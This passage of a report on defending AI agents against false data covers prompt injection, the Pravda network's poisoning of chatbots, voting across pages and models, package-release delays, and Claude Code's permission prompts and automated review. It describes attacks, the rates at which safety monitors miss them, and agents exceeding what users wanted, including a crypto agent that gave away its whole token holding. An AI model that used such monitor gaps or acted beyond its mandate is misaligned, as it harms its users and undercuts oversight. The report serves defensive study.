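| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

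Going from no added defence to strict mode lowered the agent's task completion rate by 50 percentage points, a loss of more than half of the tasks it had been able to do. A company is unlikely to accept that in a general assistant, but it might in an agent that does one narrow job, such as matching invoices to orders, where the developers can write exact rules and leave everything unusual to a person.

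Those rules are hard to write because each tool needs its own, and a rule that is slightly too loose or too tight will let attacks through or block legitimate requests. Progent's rules stopped an attack only when they happened to restrict the detail the attacker had changed. Researchers have tried using AI models to write the rules, but Choi and colleagues know of no practical method that produces fine-grained ones accurately. The 36.5% therefore applies to one implementation with one set of rules on one model, and better rules might recover some of the loss.

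Random codes, the defence that protected ChatGPT Atlas, add little overhead by comparison. In the simpler test on single models, adding them to structured records cut the attack success rate from 31–43% to at most 3%. They protected complete agents less well, because an agent that added up a whole list sometimes included a forged entry that lacked the right code. The codes also have to be attached to named fields or numbered items, and much of what an agent reads is plain prose.

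Another defense for structured records was to remove special characters from outside text. This cut the attack success rate to 3% or less, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell to about 70%, partly because web addresses and file paths need those characters.

### A valid type and a false value

Even perfect typed extraction controls only the form of the data that gets through. Suppose an agent pays invoices and accepts only an amount, a due date and an account number from each one. A fraudster sends an invoice for $4,800, due on Friday, with the number of a real account. All three values have the correct type, the invoice contains no instruction or forged record, and the model reads it accurately, but the agent still pays the fraudster.

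The false bitcoin price at Ostium had the correct type too. A narrower type doesn't necessarily help. If an agent asks whether a supplier has a safety certificate and accepts only yes or no, an attacker can still supply the answer they want.

Labels can deal with part of this. A rule could require that account numbers for payments come from the company's supplier list, not from an email. Whoever adds a new supplier to the list would then need a way to confirm the account number without relying on the invoice.

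But a label, like a signature, doesn't show that a value is true. Most developers would presumably have labelled the company database in the Oracle Poisoning experiment as trusted, and the software would then have let the agent act on the false entries in that database.

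## The Pravda websites and multi-model oracles: whether more sources help an agent

An agent can guard against a false entry in a trusted database by asking several sources, but web pages are harder to combine than prices. One organisation can publish the same claim on a hundred sites, and on many subjects the better-informed people have published nothing.

### What a majority vote needs

Software can only combine answers it can compare. It can sort prices by size, but if one page about a supplier reads "certified since 2019" and another reads "meets all safety requirements", somebody has to decide whether they mean the same thing. An agent can avoid some of this by reducing each page to yes, no or no information.

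As with prices, most of the sources also have to be right, and their errors have to be independent. For five independent sources that are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance of a wrong majority is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%. Copying raises it quickly.

| Five sources, each wrong 10% of the time | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.9% |
| Two share one origin, three independent | 2.8% |
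| Three share one origin, two independent | 10% |
| All five share one origin | 10% |

If two of the five sources share an origin, the five are exactly as reliable as three independent ones. If three share an origin, that origin decides every vote, regardless of the other two sources. An attacker therefore needs a majority of only the pages that the agent retrieves, and it may retrieve just five or ten from the whole web.

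The calculation also assumes that every source provides an answer. Exchanges that list a token all quote a price for it, so a false quote can be compared with accurate ones. But few people publish a page to report that something did not happen. If three pages repeat a made-up claim and no other page mentions the subject, an agent that counts votes will find three for the claim and none against it.

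### One origin behind 150 websites

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, separate from the older site Pravda.ru. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced its management to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the sites publish in dozens of languages, and many have names that suggest a local news outlet. They write nothing original and only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators.

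The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, identified only 207 provably false claims in the network's output. Few people read the sites, and one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month. The low readership is partly why researchers suspect that the network's real audience is search engines and AI systems.

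The claims also spread to sites outside the network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that users of X attach to posts. An agent that finds the same claim on a Pravda site and on Wikipedia may therefore have only one source, if the Wikipedia article cites the Pravda site.

### Two audits with very different results

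In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025) reported a rate of 5% for four chatbots.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in 3 ways | 13 questions, each put 8 times to every chatbot |
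| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and hostile | Neutral, asking for yes or no |
| Answers that repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The last two rows show that the shares of answers with Pravda links are fairly close, even if NewsGuard's figure is raised to about 16% by excluding its two chatbots that never cite sources. The shares that repeated the falsehood differ almost sevenfold. Pravda pages were evidently reaching chatbots in both studies, so the difference seems to come more from how the chatbots handled the questions.

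The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Donald Trump's social media platform had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no Pravda links in any chatbot's answers to that question. Wording made a large difference in the Oracle Poisoning experiment too. An agent can easily be given a leading question, because a user who asks why a supplier lost its certificate assumes that it did.

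The hostile prompts, a third of NewsGuard's total, asked for misinformation outright, and some tried to get around the chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard defends them in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* on the grounds that some people use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test for misuse, but an overall figure that includes these prompts overstates the danger to someone who wants a true answer.

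The two teams also scored hedged answers differently. NewsGuard counted a false claim as misinformation even if the chatbot added a caveat, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of lumping together answers that repeated a claim and answers that flagged it as disinformation. Under its published rules, NewsGuard counts flagged claims as debunks, so this criticism seems too strong.

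The lower figure is also uncertain, because its 416 answers come from only 13 questions, with 32 answers to each. They contain far less information than answers to 416 different questions would, and the rate could have been quite different with another 13 questions.

### Grooming or missing coverage

NewsGuard interpreted its results as the success of a deliberate strategy of flooding the web with a claim so that language models pick it up from search results or training data. The American Sunlight Project calls this LLM grooming. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics that reliable publications hardly cover, so a search tool has little to return except poor sources.

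Their main evidence is that all 34 Pravda links appeared in answers to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Three of the 13 questions concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and no answer to these linked to a Pravda site. If the network had broadly infiltrated the chatbots, its pages should have turned up in those answers too.

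This is good evidence that missing coverage matters, but weaker evidence of what the network's operators intend, because anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps without choosing them. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), who also worked on the NewsGuard audit, likewise describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information, so the two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. An agent that searches a poorly covered topic finds the same false pages whether or not anyone put them there for it.

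About 14 of the 21 false answers in the academic study came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never linked to a Pravda site, so neither explanation accounts for most of them. Gemini may have taken the claims from other websites or its training data, or it may have made a mistake.

### Later tests of chatbots and propaganda

More recent chatbots did fairly well on claims that fact-checkers had already examined. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test, done with NewsGuard, of six chatbots on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Each chatbot was asked one neutral and one leading question about each narrative. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time, compared with 48% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, but this test used different claims and no hostile prompts, so we can't tell from these figures how much the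 chatbots improved. They left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did worse.

The think tank Demos got a lower figure when it tested stranger claims. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that Demos tested five models on 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by the late head of Russia's Wagner Group. The models treated the claims as true or as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of their answers, and rejected or debunked them in 52%. OpenAI objected that it had since retired the model Demos tested and had made it available only to developers.

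GDI, which studies online disinformation, sought out the hardest topics for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), choosing subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%, including answers that attributed the claim to its source or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, which works out at about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

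One of the questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Asked eight times, Mistral gave answers ranging from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Claude reported the claim but added that it could find no independent confirmation, and that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the Russian defence ministry. Counting pages would not have revealed that common origin.

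An agent can also get the origin wrong. NPR describes a claim that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after treatment. Meta AI attributed it to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The real source was a video that impersonated the magazine, and pro-Russian sites and state media had spread it. Meta AI warned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. An agent that needs a yes-or-no answer may keep only the first line and miss the warning, which a person might have read.

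Blocking the known bad sites doesn't seem to help much. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included one of them fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), although the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. NewsGuard anticipated this problem in 2025, noting that the Pravda sites copy their claims from elsewhere, so blocking them leaves the originals in place, and that new sites keep appearing. A block list also can't provide an accurate page on a topic if nobody has written one.

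It also cannot remove what a model learned in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab expects that this will almost certainly skew future models, but its tests of older propaganda had mixed results. The open model Llama 3.1 reproduced one article from the Russian state outlet RT nearly word for word, but nothing the researchers tried made it reproduce text from another Russian operation with almost 10,000 archived pages. Llama 3.1's training ended in 2023, too early for these tests to show the effect of most Pravda material. If such material gets through developers' filters, several models could learn the same falsehood from the same archive, and their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

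### Answering from each page separately

Most agents put all the pages they retrieve into the model's input together. One malicious page can then affect how the model reads the others, for example by passing off its own text as a trusted record. Developers can prevent this by keeping the pages apart:

1. The search tool retrieves a fixed number of pages, such as ten.
2. The model answers the question once for each page, without seeing the other nine.
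3. Ordinary software rejects any answer that is not yes, no or no information.
4. The software counts the votes and returns the answer with more of them.

This method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose seven pages lead to yes, one to no and two to no information, so yes is ahead by six. An attacker who replaces one of the pages can at most turn a yes into a no, which cuts the lead by two. After two replacements the vote is five to three, and after three it is tied. In general, if the winning answer has *W* votes, the runner-up has *R* and the attacker controls *m* pages, the attacker cannot change the result as long as

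*W* − *R* > 2*m*

This guarantee holds whatever the malicious pages contain, including prompt injection, because each page can influence only its own vote. It assumes that the model would answer the same way each time it read an unaltered page. It also guarantees only that the attacker cannot change the answer, so if the honest pages are mistaken, the method preserves their mistaken answer.

Checking ten pages takes ten calls to the model instead of one, although the calls can run at the same time. More seriously, the method can't answer questions that depend on more than one page. If a supplier's site gives its certificate number and the issuing body's site lists the numbers it has withdrawn, neither page alone shows that the supplier's certificate is invalid. Open-ended answers are also much harder to count than yes-or-no answers.

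The guarantee is weakest on topics with little coverage, where agents most need it. Two of the ten pages might lead to yes and the other eight to no information. The lead is then only two, and one malicious page that replaces a yes page is enough to produce a tie. A network of 150 sites might fill all ten places, and then the guarantee offers no protection. Because it only limits the damage from a few bad pages, something else has to keep their number small, such as a rule that pages with the same owner or original source share one vote.

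### Three models that read the same pages

An agent's developer could also keep one set of search results and ask several models to judge it. This can be tested on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as a team winning a championship, and an oracle later decides whether it did. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether three language models settle such questions better than one.

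The 1,189 questions came from Kalshi, a US prediction market, and from markets that had closed since May 2025, to reduce the chance that the models had seen the outcomes in training. For each question, a search tool retrieved up to ten sources. A model from OpenAI, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 each received the same material and had to answer yes or no with a confidence score. (The text of the paper gives the OpenAI model as GPT-5 Nano, but the tables give it as GPT-4o.)

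| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model, DeepSeek V3 | 82.42% |
| Majority of the three | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models read each other's reasoning | 76.11% |
| Majority if errors were independent | about 91% |

The best combination got 12 more questions right than the best single model. Kota describes the gain as statistically significant, but the tests in the paper compare the combined methods only with each other. Many questions also came from the same market and shared the same evidence, so a gain of 12 questions could easily be due to chance.

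Combining the models helped so little because they tended to be wrong together. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about seven questions. Instead, all three gave the same wrong answer on about 114, more than half of the questions the majority got wrong. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

One question was whether Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. The ten sources listed confirmed hosts without mentioning Powell, so all three models answered no, but he did host. Nobody had falsified anything. The models were like oracle operators who all read the same pool, and a fourth or fifth model would probably have drawn the same conclusion from the same pages.

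Kota gave the models identical evidence so that differences in search results wouldn't affect the comparison of their reasoning. The study therefore can't show how well three models would do if each searched separately. Their errors might overlap less, but perhaps not by much if their search tools rank the same pages highly.

Agreement between the models was more useful for flagging doubtful answers. When all three agreed, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 58% when they split two to one. On the 563 questions where they agreed and their average confidence was high, accuracy was 97.87%. Kota suggests settling such questions, 47% of the total, automatically and sending the rest to people. The confidence cut-off came from the same data, so accuracy on new questions might be lower.

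An attacker could exploit this rule. Kota did not test false pages, but points out that a page that fooled two of the three models would split the vote and bring in a person. A page that fooled all three would produce a unanimous answer, which the system settles automatically. In the Oracle Poisoning experiment, nine models all accepted the same well-made false entries, so a convincing false page may well get a unanimous vote.

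Kota attributes the poor result after debate to confidently wrong models persuading others that had been right. But the models changed only 88 of 3,567 individual answers during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two answers can't explain a fall of almost seven percentage points. The models in this test must have been doing worse before they read each other's arguments, and the reason is unclear.

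### UMA, Chainlink and the case for AI oracle networks

The prediction market Polymarket uses an oracle called UMA. As Kota describes it, someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and the outcome stands unless another person disputes it within a set time, between two hours and two days. About 1.5% of proposals are disputed. People who hold UMA's token then vote on the dispute, which takes another two to four days. The first stage needs only one attentive person to notice a false outcome, which is a much easier condition to meet than the honest majority that the vote needs.

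UMA also runs an AI system that proposes answers for about half a cent each. It sends each question either to a program that looks up data or to a model that searches the web, then compares the answer with the current price on Polymarket. It can also reply that it is too early to tell. Kota puts the system's accuracy at about 90% in one place and about 78% in another. The comparison with market prices may catch honest mistakes, but it is weak protection against manipulation because the people who profit from a false answer trade in that market.

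Chainlink tested a single model, GPT-4o, on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. The model was right on 89.3% overall, with 99.7% for sports and 84.3% for politics. Every market in the test had seen more than $100,000 of trading, and Kota notes that such markets tend to have plenty of information about them. The test therefore largely avoided the thinly covered topics on which chatbots do worst. It also did not exclude events the model might have seen in training.

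Oracle companies argue that a network of operators is harder to corrupt than a single one, especially if each operator has money to lose. Chainlink aims to make the bribe needed to corrupt its network grow faster than the operators' total deposits. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) describes a proposal to apply a similar idea to AI. It came from Supra, whose verifier later failed at Bonzo Lend. Each operator would run an AI agent that locks up collateral and gains or loses money according to its performance.

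Deposits are a sensible defence against bribery and carelessness, but Kota's three models made the same mistakes without being bribed. Penalties could make matters worse if the network measured performance by agreement with the majority, because a model would be fined for a correct answer when the other two were wrong. On election questions, the best single model was right 95.0% of the time and the combined vote 91.3%, partly because two models sometimes outvoted one that was right.

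Caldarelli argues that AI can help an oracle filter its data but inherits the limits of the data it receives. Caldarelli also warns that networks with many reporters remain open to collusion and to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. A compulsory deposit makes it expensive to pose as many operators, but it does not raise the cost of publishing the web pages that the operators' models read.

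## Package release delays and permission prompts: slowing and stopping agents

Checking several sources doesn't protect an agent when they all repeat the same falsehood, and it isn't possible when only one source exists. Delays and limits on the agent's actions don't require it to tell true data from false. A delay, such as MakerDAO's hour-long price queue, gives people time to find a falsehood before the system acts on it. A limit on the agent's actions keeps the loss small even if nobody finds the falsehood in time.

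The best evidence on delay for agents comes from packages, the ready-made pieces of software that programmers and coding agents download from public registries.

### Waiting before installing a new version

A package manager is a program that downloads packages for a project. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript, a new version becomes available worldwide within seconds of publication (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*). Someone who steals a maintainer's account can therefore publish a malicious version that automated tools install almost at once.

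A release delay, or cooldown, makes the package manager ignore versions younger than a set age. The manager reads each version's publication time from the registry and installs the newest version that is old enough. Suppose a package has three versions, published 30 days, nine days and two hours ago. With a seven-day delay, the manager installs the nine-day-old version.

The rule applies to whoever runs the install command, so it protects coding agents as well as people. Agents particularly need it. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents programming tasks without telling them which packages to use. In all 61 relevant runs with npm and with PyPI, the main Python registry, the agents chose the newest release or wrote a requirement that allowed it.

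Interest in delays grew after a series of attacks. In September 2025 an attacker phished an npm maintainer's login and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, these packages together are downloaded more than two billion times a week, and the malicious versions stayed online for about two hours. The package managers pnpm and Yarn added a delay setting that same month, and npm followed in February 2026. An attack on the Python package LiteLLM in March led Willison (2026) to return to the idea. A week later an attacker published malicious versions of axios, another very popular JavaScript package. Datadog Security Labs concludes that even a one-day delay would have blocked those versions.

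Few projects turn on an optional delay for package updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 turned on its delay in the ten months after GitHub released the option. They did so mostly for security and most often set the delay to seven days. GitHub has since made a three-day delay the default.

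npm's own setting is still off by default, which for most projects amounts to not having it, as Robert argues. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* gives a default of one day. But Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, points out that this default is loose: if no version is old enough, pnpm installs a newer one anyway. In recent versions of pnpm, a delay that the user sets explicitly is strict.

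### How long malicious releases stay online

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and for at most two and a half days where the removal time is known. The study compared delays with an optional pnpm rule that refuses a release with weaker provenance than an earlier one.

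| Rule | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 |
|---|---|
| Provenance rule | 17 |
| Strict one-day delay | 36 |
| Strict seven-day delay | 40 |
| One-day delay and provenance rule together | 41 |

The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 releases past the provenance rule by adding the missing evidence, but they could not have made a new release older. The provenance rule also blocked a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

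These figures probably overstate how well delays work, because they include only discovered attacks. GitHub acknowledges that a delay does little against a backdoor that lies dormant or a maintainer who sabotages their own package. If most users wait a week, attackers also have a reason to keep their code inactive for longer.

A delay can also fail because it isn't running. In May 2026 a contributor to Nx, a set of programming tools, installed a malicious package 77 minutes after its publication. Hsu, in *Postmortem*, reports that the project had set a seven-day delay, but its version of pnpm was too old to support the setting and ignored it without warning. Inverse Finance's 30-minute price average had failed in a similar way. The package also had valid provenance, because the attackers had published it through the package's real release system. A week later, someone used the contributor's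 stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Nx's extension for a popular code editor.

### Who inspects the data during the delay

Waiting helps only if someone examines the data in the meantime. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described an attack on language models trained on Wikipedia snapshots, which are taken on a predictable schedule. Someone who makes a false edit just before a snapshot can get it into the training data, even if volunteers remove it from the live page minutes later. Holding back recent edits would help because it would give those volunteers time to check them.

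Companies also inspect packages, and pnpm names four that look for malicious releases. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that delays depend on less careful users, who install a bad release first and suffer the consequences. If everyone waited, Paterson argues, no one would be left to report the problem.

The objection is partly right, because some discoveries would come later if everyone waited a week. Victims presumably find some attacks, and the figures on how quickly attacks are discovered date from years when few people waited. But security companies can scan a package without using it in a product, and maintainers can spot a release they didn't make. A maintainer discovered the malicious Nx extension from a routine email announcing a release that nobody had planned.

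Most web pages have no comparable inspectors. An agent that ignored every page less than a week old would miss recent news, and an attacker could get around the rule by publishing a week earlier. The agent would also need a date it could trust. npm records when it received a package, but the publisher of a web page chooses the date printed on it. Even some software delays rely on the wrong date. Nesbitt notes that for one type of component, Dependabot uses the date of the last code change, so a version written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day delay.

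### Late security fixes

A delay holds back good releases along with bad ones. If a maintainer releases a fix for a security flaw today, a project with a seven-day delay stays exposed for another week, just when the flaw has become public.

Most tools therefore make exceptions. Dependabot's security updates skip the delay. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts it when the installed version has a known flaw. npm has added an exemption list and a warning when the delay blocks a fix. These exceptions generally depend on someone announcing the flaw or noticing the fix, so a fix that a maintainer releases quietly still has to wait.

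YUL, Sharma and colleagues' tool, does the opposite and blocks a coding agent from choosing any package version except the newest. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%, often because they used a version number from training. With YUL, more than 90% of the runs that began with an outdated version ended with the newest. Sharma and colleagues cite research showing that systems with outdated packages are four times as likely to have security problems, though teams that neglect updates may also neglect other precautions.

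YUL would also push an agent towards a malicious release for as long as that release was the newest. A better rule would require the newest version that is at least three days old, with an exception for known fixes. Three extra days is a short delay compared with normal practice. Sharma and colleagues quote an industry figure that the median package in production services is 278 days behind its latest major version.

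### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

A delay can't stop an agent from deleting the wrong files, so developers often make the agent ask for permission first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally showed the user each command or file change and waited for approval. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

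Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether users were checking, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a pattern often called approval fatigue.

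The testers were working on practice projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting a live system might do better. But real users also behave as if the prompts are a nuisance, and they started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests people pay more attention to an occasional question about something substantial.

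### What automated review changed

In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions on several of its plans. It works as follows:

1. Ordinary software allows actions on a fixed safe list, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder.
2. A language model gives every other action a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking.
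3. If the quick check flags an action, the model examines it again with more reasoning.
4. If the model still objects, the software blocks the action and tells the agent to find a safer way.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or tool results, which might contain a prompt injection. A separate filter scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

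On the dangerous commands that the testers saw, auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic has published several other error rates.

| Test | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements to auto mode | Missed 7% |

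The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but it is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate, partly because auto mode doesn't review file edits inside the project.

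In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when permission checks were bypassed, so the result is stronger evidence that the models resist injections than that the review stops them.

Anthropic's comparison shows that automated review beats inattentive people. The company itself advises careful human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

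Neither method does much against false data. If a false page about a safety certificate leads an agent to propose an order, the order still matches the user's request, and the reviewing model doesn't receive the page. A person who sees only "place order with this supplier?" can't detect the problem either. The prompt would be more useful if it showed the certificate number and linked to the issuing body's register.

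### Limits for agents that hold money

Mistakes with cryptocurrency are especially costly because nobody can normally reverse a completed transaction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) therefore stresses checks and simulation before an agent signs anything.

One well-documented loss involved Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own social media account and a wallet holding $50,000. Strangers had created a cryptocurrency in its name and given it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. In February 2026, someone asked the agent for about $320, supposedly for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of the tokens to send, then sent all the tokens it held.

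In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer, pashpashpash, traced the mistake to lost memory. The agent's session had crashed because a tool request's name was too long. In a new session, the agent reread its old conversations and resumed its habit of giving tokens to strangers, but it didn't recover the fact that it already owned 52 million of the tokens. When it checked its balance after the purchase, it assumed it had just bought the whole amount.

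The request for money may have been a lie, but the agent would have sent only about $300 if it had known its balance, so neither false data nor prompt injection caused the loss. The developer valued the tokens it sent at $450,000. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* puts their value at $250,000 and reports that the recipient could sell them for only about $40,000, because few people were buying.

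Three common controls would have affected this transfer differently.

| Control | What it checks | Effect on this transfer | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Whether the amount is below a set limit | Blocks it, if the limit is anywhere near the usual gift | Losses below the limit |
| Allowed-recipient list | Whether the owner has approved the address | Blocks it, along with every other gift to a stranger | Wrong payments to approved addresses |
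| Transaction simulation | What the transaction would do to the wallet, before signing | Shows the token balance falling to zero | A bad decision carried out correctly |

These controls compare an amount, an address or a balance with a rule that someone set in advance, so they work without determining whether a web page or message is true. Simulation needs such a rule too, for example one that blocks any transaction that would send more than a tenth of the wallet's holdings. Otherwise the agent may see that the balance would fall to zero and sign anyway.

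A wallet that caps each transfer at $500 can still lose $50,000 if the agent makes 100 transfers, so it also needs a daily cap. The largest possible loss is then roughly the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. With a cap of $1,000 a day, a fault that begins on Friday morning and goes unnoticed until Monday morning can lose at most about $3,000. As with caps on collateral, a limit in tokens is safer than one in dollars, because a false price can let the agent send more tokens under a dollar limit.

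The wallet has to enforce the limits itself. Anyone who holds an ordinary wallet's private key can spend everything in it, so telling the agent to spend less cannot stop it from spending more. Algithami describes programmable wallets, in which a smart contract holds the money and controls which transactions go through. The agent's key can then authorise only what the contract permits, even if an attacker steals it.

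A transaction's result may also differ from the simulated one, because other traders can see many transactions before they take effect and place their own first. An agent can reduce this risk by setting the transaction to fail if it would receive less than a minimum amount.

Developers can limit coding agents in a similar way. The Hacker News (2026) reported that version 12 of npm no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the user allows them. Attackers have often used these scripts to run malicious code as soon as a package is installed. The new default prevents this without anyone having to judge whether a package is malicious, but it wouldn't have stopped the September 2025 attack on chalk and debug, in which the malicious code ran inside applications that used those packages.

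### When an agent can safely do nothing

A system that blocks an agent's actions also needs a rule for what happens next. When an action is blocked in auto mode, Claude Code usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the program ends. Stopping is usually acceptable in programming, because the files stay where they are and someone can resume the work later.

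For other tasks, stopping can cause harm.

| Task | What happens if the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier | The order is late |
| Installing a new package | The project keeps its old version, including any known flaws |
| Moving records to a new database | Some records may be in one place and some in the other |
| Protecting a loan from liquidation | The collateral may fall in value until someone liquidates the loan |

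Doing nothing is safe when the situation won't get worse by itself and the agent isn't partway through a change. Developers can make more tasks meet these conditions by putting every check before the first irreversible step, or by grouping the steps so that either all of them take effect or none do, as in a blockchain transaction.

A restarted agent should look up its balances, unfinished payments and open orders before acting, instead of relying on a record of what it was doing earlier. Lobstar Wilde lost its tokens after a crash because its saved files described its personality and tools but not its current holdings.

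As with DeFi lending, if an agent must stop whenever its sources disagree, an attacker can halt it with one false page. It helps to limit how long the agent waits before it passes the question to a named person.

When waiting is dangerous and nobody may be available to step in, the owner can choose a cautious action in advance. For example, if an agent is protecting a loan and its two price sources disagree about whether the collateral has fallen in value, the owner could let it repay part of the debt from money set aside for this purpose. The repayment may prevent a liquidation if the lower price is true, and the owner loses little by repaying early if it is false. The agent doesn't have to decide which source is right, and a cap on the repayment limits how much an attacker could make it spend.
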